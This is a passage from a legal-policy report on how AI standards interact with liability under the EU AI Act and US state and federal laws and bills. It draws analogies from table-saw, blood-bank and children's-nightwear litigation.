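The Act's coverage of these incidents is disputed. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the code's safety chapter expressly includes development before release. The companies' voluntary promises under the code make the Commission's questions easier to justify but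 cannot widen its power to impose fines. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have to show that the companies also broke a duty attached to a model already on the market.

The safety duties also depend heavily on developers' own reports. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups call on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. Without such checks, a developer that follows the code only on paper could get much the same treatment as one that follows it in practice.

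### Why conformity does not block injury claims

The main authority on private claims is *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016. A builder bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone made it swell, which cracked the floors and ceilings. The builder sued under Irish sales law, which required the stone to be of merchantable quality and fit for its purpose.

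A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and under an EU directive, construction products that met such a standard were presumed fit for use. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether that presumption bound a court hearing a claim under a sales contract. The Court of Justice held that it did not, because the directive was meant to remove barriers to trade between member states, not to determine what a seller owed a buyer.

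The ruling concerned a contract and an older directive, so it does not formally decide a claim for injuries caused by AI. But the text of the AI Act supports the same answer. Article 40 creates a presumption of conformity with the Act's own requirements and does not mention civil liability. Recital 9 adds that people's rights under other EU law, including compensation for defective products, "remain unaffected and fully applicable".

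The technician in the valve accident could therefore sue Kestrin under the product liability directive even if Kestrin had followed every relevant standard and the code. A court might treat that compliance as evidence that the model was reasonably safe. The code would probably be weak evidence in her case, because it concerns systemic risks, which do not include a burn from one faulty valve. Kestrin could have excellent tests for whether its model helps people make weapons but no tests for false maintenance records.

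### Should private committees write public rules?

The best argument for the presumption is legal certainty. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company cannot easily predict what an official will find appropriate. A standard gives its engineers something definite to design for. Small firms could benefit most, because they are least able to pay lawyers to defend their own methods. In its request for standards, the European Commission expected them to help small firms compete on equal terms. The European Parliament and Council also expect standards that combine the AI Act with other product laws to lower these firms' costs.

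These benefits depend on standards, and small firms have so far had to plan without most of them. The argument is also much weaker for frontier models. If the code's drafters were right about the number of providers, the presumption would benefit only a handful of companies, several of them among the largest in the world. They can afford to explain their safety measures directly to the AI Office.

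Critics object that the system lets private bodies make public rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that precise AI standards are hard to write, especially for harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. How much unequal treatment to tolerate in a hiring system is both a political and a technical question, and companies and consultancies held more than half the seats on the committee that would answer it. EU law has restricted this kind of delegation since the *Meroni* ruling of 1958, in which the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may not give outside bodies wide discretion over policy.

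Defenders of this arrangement reply that the Commission stays in charge, since it requests the standard, reviews the text and decides whether to publish the reference. In *James Elliott*, the Court's Advocate General called the arrangement a "controlled" delegation of legislative power. The Court relied on the Commission's supervision when it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Companies can also comply with the law without following the standard.

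The Commission's control over a standard depends on how well its officials can judge the text. They can readily check a draft against a precise legal requirement, but a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy leaves most of the decision to the standards committee. Companies are free to use other methods, but that freedom is worth less when a company that departs from the standard has to pay for an outside assessment.

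A 2022 ruling on cigarettes illustrates the risk. Dutch campaigners against youth smoking argued that the ISO method for measuring tar and nicotine understated what smokers inhale, because the machine left open tiny filter holes that fingers and lips normally cover. The Court of Justice accepted that EU law could refer to the ISO method, but held that the method could not bind the public at large unless the Official Journal had published it. The Journal normally publishes only the references of harmonised standards, so readers have to find or buy the text elsewhere.

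The code of practice avoids some of these problems, since anyone can read it for free and independent experts led the drafting. But no parliament voted on its contents either, and the companies it was meant to restrain commented on several drafts.

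## Which US laws reward or require compliance with AI standards?

American states have begun to write AI standards into their laws, but those passed so far benefit developers much less than the EU's presumption of conformity does. California and New York require frontier developers to explain how they use standards. Texas offers a defence to companies that follow a standard, but only when the state attorney general sues. None of these laws would stop the injured technician from suing Kestrin, the hypothetical developer in the valve accident. Some proposed bills would block suits like hers, and others would make them easier.

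### Duties to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Fryc quotes the clause on standards, which covers "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

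The framework only has to describe how the developer approaches incorporating AI standards. A developer could satisfy this requirement by writing that it had read ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to follow it. Claiming to follow a standard is riskier, because the act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about that compliance. A commitment to a voluntary standard can therefore become enforceable, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to limit what they commit to.

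Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these duties, up to $1 million per violation. The technician could still show a jury what Kestrin had published, but it might not help her much, because SB 53 frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A framework could therefore comply fully without mentioning maintenance records.

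New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Fryc, developers must disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards. The attorney general enforces this act too, and it gives injured people no right to sue for violations.

Neither law requires the standard to be current. California makes developers review their frameworks at least once a year, but a developer can finish the review and keep the old standard. Montana's narrower law requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to adopt a risk-management framework that considers outside standards. If the chemical plant in the valve accident fell under that law, the duty would fall on the plant, not on Kestrin.

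### Defences against the attorney general

Texas's HB 149, also in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building an AI system to encourage people to harm themselves. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile. Complying with another nationally or internationally recognised risk-management framework also qualifies, so a company could probably rely on ISO/IEC 42001.

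Fryc describes this as a defence for companies that comply with such a framework, but the company must also find the violation itself. The extra reward for following NIST is small for two reasons. The same section protects a defendant that discovers the violation through red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, whether or not the company follows any standard. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

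Any defendant in an enforcement action can invoke the defence, whether it developed the system or only deployed it. But only the attorney general can enforce HB 149, and the act creates no private right to sue, so the technician would bring her claim under ordinary injury law, where the defence does not apply.

The phrase "most recent version" only rules out superseded editions, so a company can rely on NIST's July 2024 profile until NIST replaces it, however much practice has changed. The phrase also seems to apply only to the NIST document and not to the other recognised frameworks.

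Colorado once went further with its 2024 act, SB 24-205, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies that used these systems, called deployers, had to run a risk-management programme based on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a recognised equivalent. A developer or deployer also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation while complying with the latest version of those documents. The defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, and the act did not affect other legal claims.

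No company ever used it. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026, and a working group proposed a revision that, as Fryc notes, removed every mention of external standards. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the 2024 act with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that relies on notices and record-keeping and takes effect in January 2027. So nobody could observe whether the 2024 act, the first American statute to reward compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, made companies more careful.

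Two other bills in Fryc's survey take different approaches. Washington's HB 2157 would presume that a company following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 conforms with the statute, much as the EU presumes conformity with the AI Act. New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate qualifying standards in addition to NIST's. This could help with lagging standards if the attorney general recognised a better document as soon as one appeared.

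### Bills that would block injury suits

The bills that matter most to the technician are Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792, which would all give developers a safe harbour from private product liability suits. They go further than the Texas law, whose defence does not apply in private suits, although Fryc says they follow Texas's approach.

To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-team test results. A company that only deployed the system would need a risk-management framework that incorporates external standards.

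Kestrin's protection under such a law would depend on what "best practices" means, which is ambiguous in much the same way as Nebraska's state-of-the-art statute. If a court took the phrase to mean what most developers do, the bill would override *The T. J. Hooper*, the tugboat case, for AI companies that file a data sheet. If the court instead compared Kestrin with the two competitors that ran the maintenance-log test, the safe harbour would give Kestrin little more protection than it could get by defending a negligence claim.

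Fryc lists all four bills as proposals. Maryland's session ended in April 2026 and Vermont's two-year session ended soon afterwards, so legislators in those states would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed. The two Illinois bills can remain pending until January 2027.

Illinois SB 3444 would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" without requiring it to comply with any outside standard. The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To be protected, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published its own safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026 and Anthropic opposed it.

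A developer could set its own standard and gain immunity by publishing it. Carelessness short of recklessness would not remove that immunity. The bill would not help Kestrin in the valve accident, because one burned technician is far below the threshold. It would protect developers only when the harm was enormous, which is also when victims are least likely to recover their losses elsewhere.

Illinois lawmakers did not pass SB 3444 in the spring session. They did pass a separate safety bill for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

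### Proposals to widen liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) cause harm. The technician would be one of those third parties, because Kestrin's customer was the chemical plant, not her.

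An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for design defects, failures to warn and broken promises about a product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces parts of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict. Graham's (2026) *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. That bill includes criminal as well as civil liability.

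In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published model bills, which are templates that have no force until a state adopts them. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is the most direct answer to the safe-harbour bills. It provides that complying with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability".

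Kestrin would also lose its argument that an online service is not a product, because the model bill covers frontier models however a developer delivers them. A court would have to consider whether people could realistically control the model, and whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures and had tested the model properly before release. The testing factors include any high-risk field in which the developer could foresee the model being used. Kestrin would have to keep its evaluation results for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against it.

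Under the model bill, courts would apply the bill's factors in light of the state of the art at the time of the conduct, but a developer that matched the state of the art could still lose if its model fell short of the practices the bill describes. The technician would therefore still have an argument if the whole industry had neglected a test. That argument is less precise than it seems, because the bill describes those practices largely in terms of what is "reasonable" or "adequate". A court would still need something to measure the developer's conduct against, and lawyers would soon offer standards and competitors' practices.

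A second template, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting with explosives. Whether a developer complied with standards would then hardly matter. SB 3444 would apply nearly the opposite rule to largely the same disasters.

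### What older shields did

A Michigan drug law shows how strong a statutory shield can be. From 1996, the law treated a drug as not defective, and its maker as not liable, if the FDA had approved the drug and both the drug and its label complied with that approval. It made exceptions for companies that bribed the agency or withheld information that would have changed its decision. A patient could not win by proving that the FDA had missed a danger or that its approval was out of date.

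In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), people who had taken the diet drugs known as fen-phen argued that the rule unconstitutionally gave the legislature's power to a federal agency. A lower appeals court agreed, but the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that the FDA makes drug approval decisions for its own purposes, and that the legislature had simply attached a legal consequence to those decisions.

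The same question would arise if a state tied immunity to a consensus standard. ISO also writes standards for its own purposes, so *Taylor* offers some support. The comparison weakens once the committee knows its text will decide who can sue, especially if companies that would benefit hold many of the seats. A state could avoid the problem by naming a fixed edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, but that edition would become more outdated every year. Requiring the latest edition would keep the law more current but let a private committee change it.

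The exception for deceiving the FDA was also hard to use. In 2004 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that patients could invoke it only if the federal government had found that the company committed fraud. Another federal appeals court disagreed, and the US Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings in place. An AI safe harbour's exception for lying to an auditor could fail in the same way if injured people had to wait for an official finding. Michigan repealed the drug rule in 2023, effective early 2024.

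Under Texas's product liability statute, a manufacturer that complied with mandatory federal safety standards is presumed not liable. The claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the standards were "inadequate to protect the public" from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information.

The rebuttal succeeded in *Toyota Motor Sales v. Reavis* (2021). When another driver hit the Reavis family's 2002 Lexus from behind, the front seats collapsed backwards and the two children behind them suffered severe head injuries. The seats met the federal strength standard, which dated from the 1960s. A jury nevertheless awarded the family more than $200 million, and a Dallas appeals court held that there was enough evidence that the standard was inadequate.

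That rule handles a lagging standard far better than Michigan's did, but it puts a heavy burden on the injured person. Her experts have to show that the standard fails to protect the public, as well as that the product was unsafe. Experts on seat strength can draw on decades of crash data. Someone challenging a three-year-old AI standard could point to how fast the field is changing, but would have far fewer accidents to cite.

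The Texas presumption also applies only if the standard governed the risk that caused the harm. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court denied the presumption to a carmaker that had met the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash, because the claim concerned a wiring fault that stopped an airbag from inflating, and the rule did not govern that fault. Kestrin could not claim the presumption by complying with ISO/IEC 42001, whatever risk caused the harm, because that standard is neither federal nor mandatory.

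### When federal law displaces a claim

Pre-emption can protect a company more completely than any of these state laws, because it removes the claim instead of giving the company a defence. Congress can expressly displace state law. Even if it doesn't, a court can find a state claim pre-empted because it conflicts with federal law.

In *Geier v. American Honda*, the airbag case, the Supreme Court rejected the driver's claim by five votes to four because it conflicted with the Department of Transportation's aim of having carmakers introduce different restraints gradually. The Court did so even though the federal statute said that complying with a safety standard did not exempt anyone from liability at common law. But in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim about a type of seat belt, even though the federal rule gave carmakers a choice, because preserving that choice was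 not an important aim of the rule.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The FDA had approved the device under its most demanding procedure, which took an average of about 1,200 hours per application. A federal statute barred states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Supreme Court held that state requirements included the duties on which injury claims rest. The patient therefore lost without a trial on whether the catheter was safe. In 1996 the Court had let similar claims proceed against a device that the FDA had cleared after briefly checking that it was similar to an older one.

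In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld an award to Diana Levine, who lost part of her arm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the drug's label. But Congress had passed no express pre-emption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. The Court reasoned that the manufacturer remained responsible for its label at all times.

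Congress could require frontier developers to pass an audit based on a federal standard. If the law set a minimum and left Kestrin free to run more tests, *Wyeth* would help the technician. Her case would be much harder if the law barred additional state "requirements" and an agency had approved Kestrin's particular model. Even if the standard fell years behind, she would have no chance to prove it inadequate, as the Reavis family was able to do, and only Congress or the agency could correct it.

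### Federal proposals in December 2026

No federal statute currently displaces injury claims about AI in general. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. His administration has also come to favour liability as a way to keep AI safe. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may not be strong enough, and there are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be.

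Most of that existing liability law is state law. A federal statute that displaced too much of it would remove the remedy the administration says it wants to rely on, so the wording of each pre-emption clause is very important.

In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the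 Great American AI Act* (2026).

Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the same day. According to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan can consistently support both this bill and the CLAIM Act as long as the national rules replace state AI regulations and do not affect injury claims.

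Two Senate drafts would impose new duties on AI companies and pre-empt state AI laws. A March 2026 text by Senator Marsha Blackburn would create negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against AI developers while displacing state AI regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Under a federal duty of care, courts would still have to decide what counts as careful, and they would probably rely partly on standards.

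#### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically check frontier developers and their models, and would have to report certain catastrophic risks to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a release if the risk involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal body could suspend a model.

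The draft would also pre-empt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Injury claims are not among the pre-empted laws it lists, but *Riegel* shows how a court can read a general word such as "requirement" to cover them, and the technician's claim is essentially that Kestrin should have run another evaluation. Anthropic told lawmakers that its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

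Critics also objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they evaluate, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If so, a developer could have a current audit based on tests that better evaluators had already abandoned. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

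Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive the change, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. President Trump can still veto a bill, so a liability law will probably need support from both parties.

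### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Standard it names | Effect | Applies to private injury suits? | Must the standard be current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | None by name | Developer must publish how it approaches standards | No | No, but the developer reviews its framework yearly |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None by name | Similar to California | No | No |
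| Texas HB 149 (in force) | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Defence for a company that finds its own violation | No | Most recent version of the NIST profile; unclear for others |
| Colorado's 2024 act (replaced before it took effect) | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Defence for a company that finds and cures a violation | No | Latest version |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 (proposed) | "Industry best practices" for developers | Safe harbour from product liability | Yes | Depends on how courts read "best" |
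| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | The developer's own protocol | No liability for critical harms unless intentional or reckless | Yes, for very large disasters only | No |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill (template) | None by name | Compliance does not by itself defeat a claim | Yes | Courts consider the state of the art at the time |
| Michigan's drug rule (1996 to 2024) | FDA approval | Complete bar, with exceptions for fraud and bribery | Yes | No |
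| Texas's product presumption (in force) | Mandatory federal safety standards | Rebuttable presumption of no liability | Yes | No, but the claimant can prove it inadequate |

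## What happened in other industries when standards lagged?

Most American laws on AI standards are too new to have changed anyone's behaviour, so evidence about lagging standards has to come from older industries. Makers of table saws and children's nightwear, and blood banks in the early 1980s, followed the standards of their day although a safer option existed. Injured people sued, and several won, but their verdicts did not bring the standards up to date. The saw standard still did not require the safer design two decades later, and practice in the other two industries had changed before the courts ruled. Medicine provides better measurements because researchers have compared doctors' behaviour before and after states changed the legal standard.

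### Table saws

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a brake for table saws that detects when skin touches the spinning blade, stops the blade and pulls it below the table. The user gets a nick instead of losing a finger. Gass founded a company called SawStop and showed a prototype to the large manufacturers in 2000. Several wanted to license the brake, but by June 2002 the main negotiations had collapsed.

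Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a safety organisation, wrote the voluntary standard for table saws, which relied on blade guards. From January 2010 it required a better guard, but users often took the guard off to see the blade or make certain cuts. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimates that emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in 2010 and about the same number in 2021. The flat trend suggests that the standard achieved little, though the agency did not account for changes in how people used their saws. UL ballots in 2015 and 2016 on requiring a brake both failed.

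Carlos Osorio was working for a flooring contractor in April 2005 when his hand slipped into the blade of a $179 Ryobi saw. He sued in Massachusetts, where Gass testified that the brake would add less than $150 to the price. Ryobi argued that the brake would make a small saw heavier and much more expensive, and that wet wood could trigger it. No major manufacturer had adopted the brake. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, even though he had not been using the blade guard and the jury found him 35% at fault.

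The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011), leaving jurors to balance the cost and weight of a safer design against the danger. The court explained that under Massachusetts law, a plaintiff does not automatically lose because nobody was using that design. The ruling goes a little further than *The T.J. Hooper*, in which some tugs already carried radios. SawStop was selling its own saws by 2005, but years later they still made up less than 1% of the market.

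At Gass's price, fitting brakes to 10,000 saws would cost $1.5 million, the same as the award to Osorio. The CPSC's figures imply that 10,000 saws cause about 30 emergency-room injuries a year. If a saw lasts ten years and the brake prevents all of these injuries, avoiding each one costs about $5,000, which is a low price for saving a finger. But the manufacturer recovers the money only if injured users would otherwise have sued and won, so a company that expects few successful lawsuits has much less reason to fit the brake.

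#### An alleged pact

SawStop had another explanation for the manufacturers' reluctance. It alleged that they met in October 2001, during their trade association's annual meeting, and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would. According to the complaint, they chose not to adopt it because adoption by one large company would help injured people sue the others. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the boycott claim detailed enough to proceed. At that stage, the judges had to assume that SawStop's account was true.

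The claim later failed without a ruling on whether the pact existed, because the Fourth Circuit held in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) that SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003 and had missed the four-year deadline. A former Ryobi engineer had testified at Osorio's trial about a secret industry vote in 2001. The 2018 opinion describes that vote as a decision to pool test data and develop a rival to Gass's brake, and the manufacturers announced a joint research venture in 2003. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to refuse a licence, since SawStop was asking for about 8% of wholesale prices for a device not yet tried on the market.

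The alleged motive is plausible even without a pact. In February 2001, a Black & Decker representative spoke about how defence lawyers might keep evidence of SawStop out of injury cases. SawStop's vice-president, who attended, took the message to be that manufacturers could call the brake unworkable as long as none of them used it. Each company could have reached that conclusion alone. *Osorio* weakened the strategy by letting a jury decide that the brake was feasible anyway, but it did not make the brake standard equipment.

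#### The federal rule

Gass and his colleagues asked the CPSC for a mandatory rule in April 2003. The agency proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. In the proposed test, a probe representing a finger moves towards the blade at one metre per second, and the saw passes if the cut is no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. Saws from SawStop and Bosch had already met that limit in the agency's own tests. The CPSC estimated the net benefit at between $1.28 billion and $2.32 billion a year.

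Small manufacturers had reason to object. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that the rule would drive most, if not all, of them out of the market. In 2017 a US trade agency had also banned imports of Bosch's saw because it infringed two SawStop patents, so a mandatory brake might have given SawStop much of the market.

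The agency withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition (Federal Register, 2025). The CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* lists it among several proposals the agency's new leadership was abandoning, and says that rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition are no longer priorities. Anyone who wants the brake can buy it, but the people most at risk may be workers like Osorio, whose employer chose the saw.

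### When a committee vote breaks antitrust law

SawStop also accused the manufacturers of corrupting UL's process, alleging that their employees and allies controlled the panel that had rejected an earlier proposal to require the brake. The Fourth Circuit dismissed this part of the case in 2015 because the alleged facts showed only ordinary participation in a lawful process, where companies may sit on a committee, argue for their own interests and vote accordingly. The judges worried that if a mistaken standard were enough for an antitrust claim, courts would have to hear appeals from every committee, and the threat of triple damages would discourage people from writing useful standards.

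The Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, and many American states and cities turn it into law. In 1980 the association's members were to vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that had nothing to do with electrical products. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

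The steel companies had not broken any of the association's rules. Allied Tube argued that it was in effect lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, and that antitrust law permits lobbying. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the decision against Allied Tube, because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

A few insiders can have the same effect without a vote. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel was a small company that had developed a new device for shutting off a boiler when the water ran low. An executive at the dominant manufacturer, who was also vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee, helped draft a letter asking the society how its code applied to such devices. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply that cast doubt on their safety, and the manufacturer's sales staff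 used it against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the men had used the authority it gave them.

Both cases offer some protection against capture of an AI committee. A developer that packed a meeting, or used a committee post to discredit a competitor's product, would risk triple damages. Antitrust law does much less about a standard that merely lags. The Fourth Circuit noted that UL had not barred SawStop from selling saws and had only declined to require other manufacturers to fit the brake. An AI committee that rejected a test for false maintenance records in an ordinary vote would be in the same position. At ISO, a minority of national bodies could block the test while following the rules.

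### Blood banks and HIV

By January 1983, researchers had strong reasons to suspect that blood transfusions could transmit AIDS, but nobody had identified the virus. In a joint statement that month, the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), the Red Cross and a third organisation recommended asking donors about symptoms, but called questions about sexual preference inappropriate. They did not recommend surrogate testing, which uses a related sign when no direct test exists. One such test looked for hepatitis B antibodies, which were common among people at risk of AIDS.

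Commercial centres that paid donors for plasma were more cautious. The National Hemophilia Foundation, whose members depended on products made from that plasma, called for direct questions to donors and an evaluation of surrogate tests. The centres soon began asking the questions and introducing the tests. A safer practice therefore existed in a neighbouring part of the industry. But a surrogate test would also reject many healthy donors, and the volunteer blood banks feared shortages.

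Susie Quintana received infected plasma in Colorado in May 1983, after a gunshot wound, and later developed AIDS. United Blood Services had followed the federal recommendations when it collected the plasma. But the donor later stated under oath that they would have answered yes to at least one of six specific questions about AIDS risk if staff had asked them.

In *United Blood Services v. Quintana*, the trial judge measured the blood bank against the rest of its industry and barred two experts from testifying that the whole industry's screening was inadequate. The jury found for the blood bank, but the Supreme Court of Colorado ordered a new trial in 1992. The court kept a professional standard for blood banks but held that the plaintiff, Quintana, should have had a chance to show that the national standard was itself deficient, as Casebriefs' *United Blood Services, Division of Blood Systems,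 Inc. v. Quintana* explains. Following the industry's standard creates only a presumption of care, which expert evidence can rebut, according to LexPlug's *United Blood Services v. Quintana*. At the second trial, the jury found the 1983 standard inadequate and awarded more than $6 million.

*Quintana* is a compromise between *The T.J. Hooper* and the rule that protects doctors who follow their profession's customs. If courts ever treated AI developers as professionals, it would let the technician in the valve accident challenge the industry's usual testing. But she would need an expert, and the trial judge had excluded one of Quintana's experts because he treated AIDS patients and did not work in blood banking. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a similar ruling could exclude most of the independent critics.

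#### Can the standard-setter be liable?

William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. The other defendants in his lawsuit settled or left the case, so only the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which had not handled the blood, went to trial. The jury found the AABB negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and held it responsible for 30% of Snyder's damages, or $405,000. The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the verdict in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

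The court relied heavily on the AABB's influence. Its members collected about half of the nation's blood, it inspected and accredited them, and the state accepted those inspections in place of its own. The director of the blood centre that supplied Snyder's hospital testified that the AABB's standards "were basically the Bible of the blood center". He would have used a screening test if the AABB had recommended one. The AABB had also heard federal scientists recommend direct questions and surrogate tests at a January 1983 meeting, and had argued against both.

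Justice Garibaldi dissented, arguing that the AABB worked much like a public regulator and so should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith. The majority answered that no statute had created the AABB, that it was not accountable to the public, and that its members had a financial interest in its decisions. A California court disagreed with the majority in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), holding that the AABB owed no duty of care. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) supports the California court's view, noting how hard it is for an association to set a standard while scientists still disagree.

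An injured person would find it harder to use *Snyder* against ISO, because ISO does not inspect or certify AI developers, and a developer can easily work without certification. A body that both wrote the tests for frontier models and decided who had passed would look much more like the AABB, especially if governments relied on its decisions. Liability could lead such a body to act on early warnings, but it could also lead the body to publish nothing, which would leave smaller companies without guidance.

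Neither ruling improved blood screening in time. Blood banks began using a direct HIV test in 1985, seven years before the Colorado decision. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995) estimated that by then more than 12,000 transfusion recipients had caught the virus, along with about half of the country's 16,000 haemophiliacs.

### Children's nightwear

In December 1969 Lee Ann Gryc, a four-year-old in Minnesota, was severely burned when she reached across an electric stove and her cotton pyjamas caught fire. The fabric, a flannelette made by Riegel Textile, met the federal flammability standard of 1953. Under that standard, a laboratory held a small flame to a strip of cloth for one second and timed how fast the cloth burned. Critics pointed out that newspaper could pass this test. The safer option was to treat the fabric with a flame retardant.

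The jury awarded $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. Riegel argued that it did not deserve punishment because it had obeyed federal law, but in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980) the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both awards, treating compliance as relevant but not decisive. One Riegel official had written that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg", and the evidence showed that the company had known for years how easily flannelette burned and how little the federal test proved.

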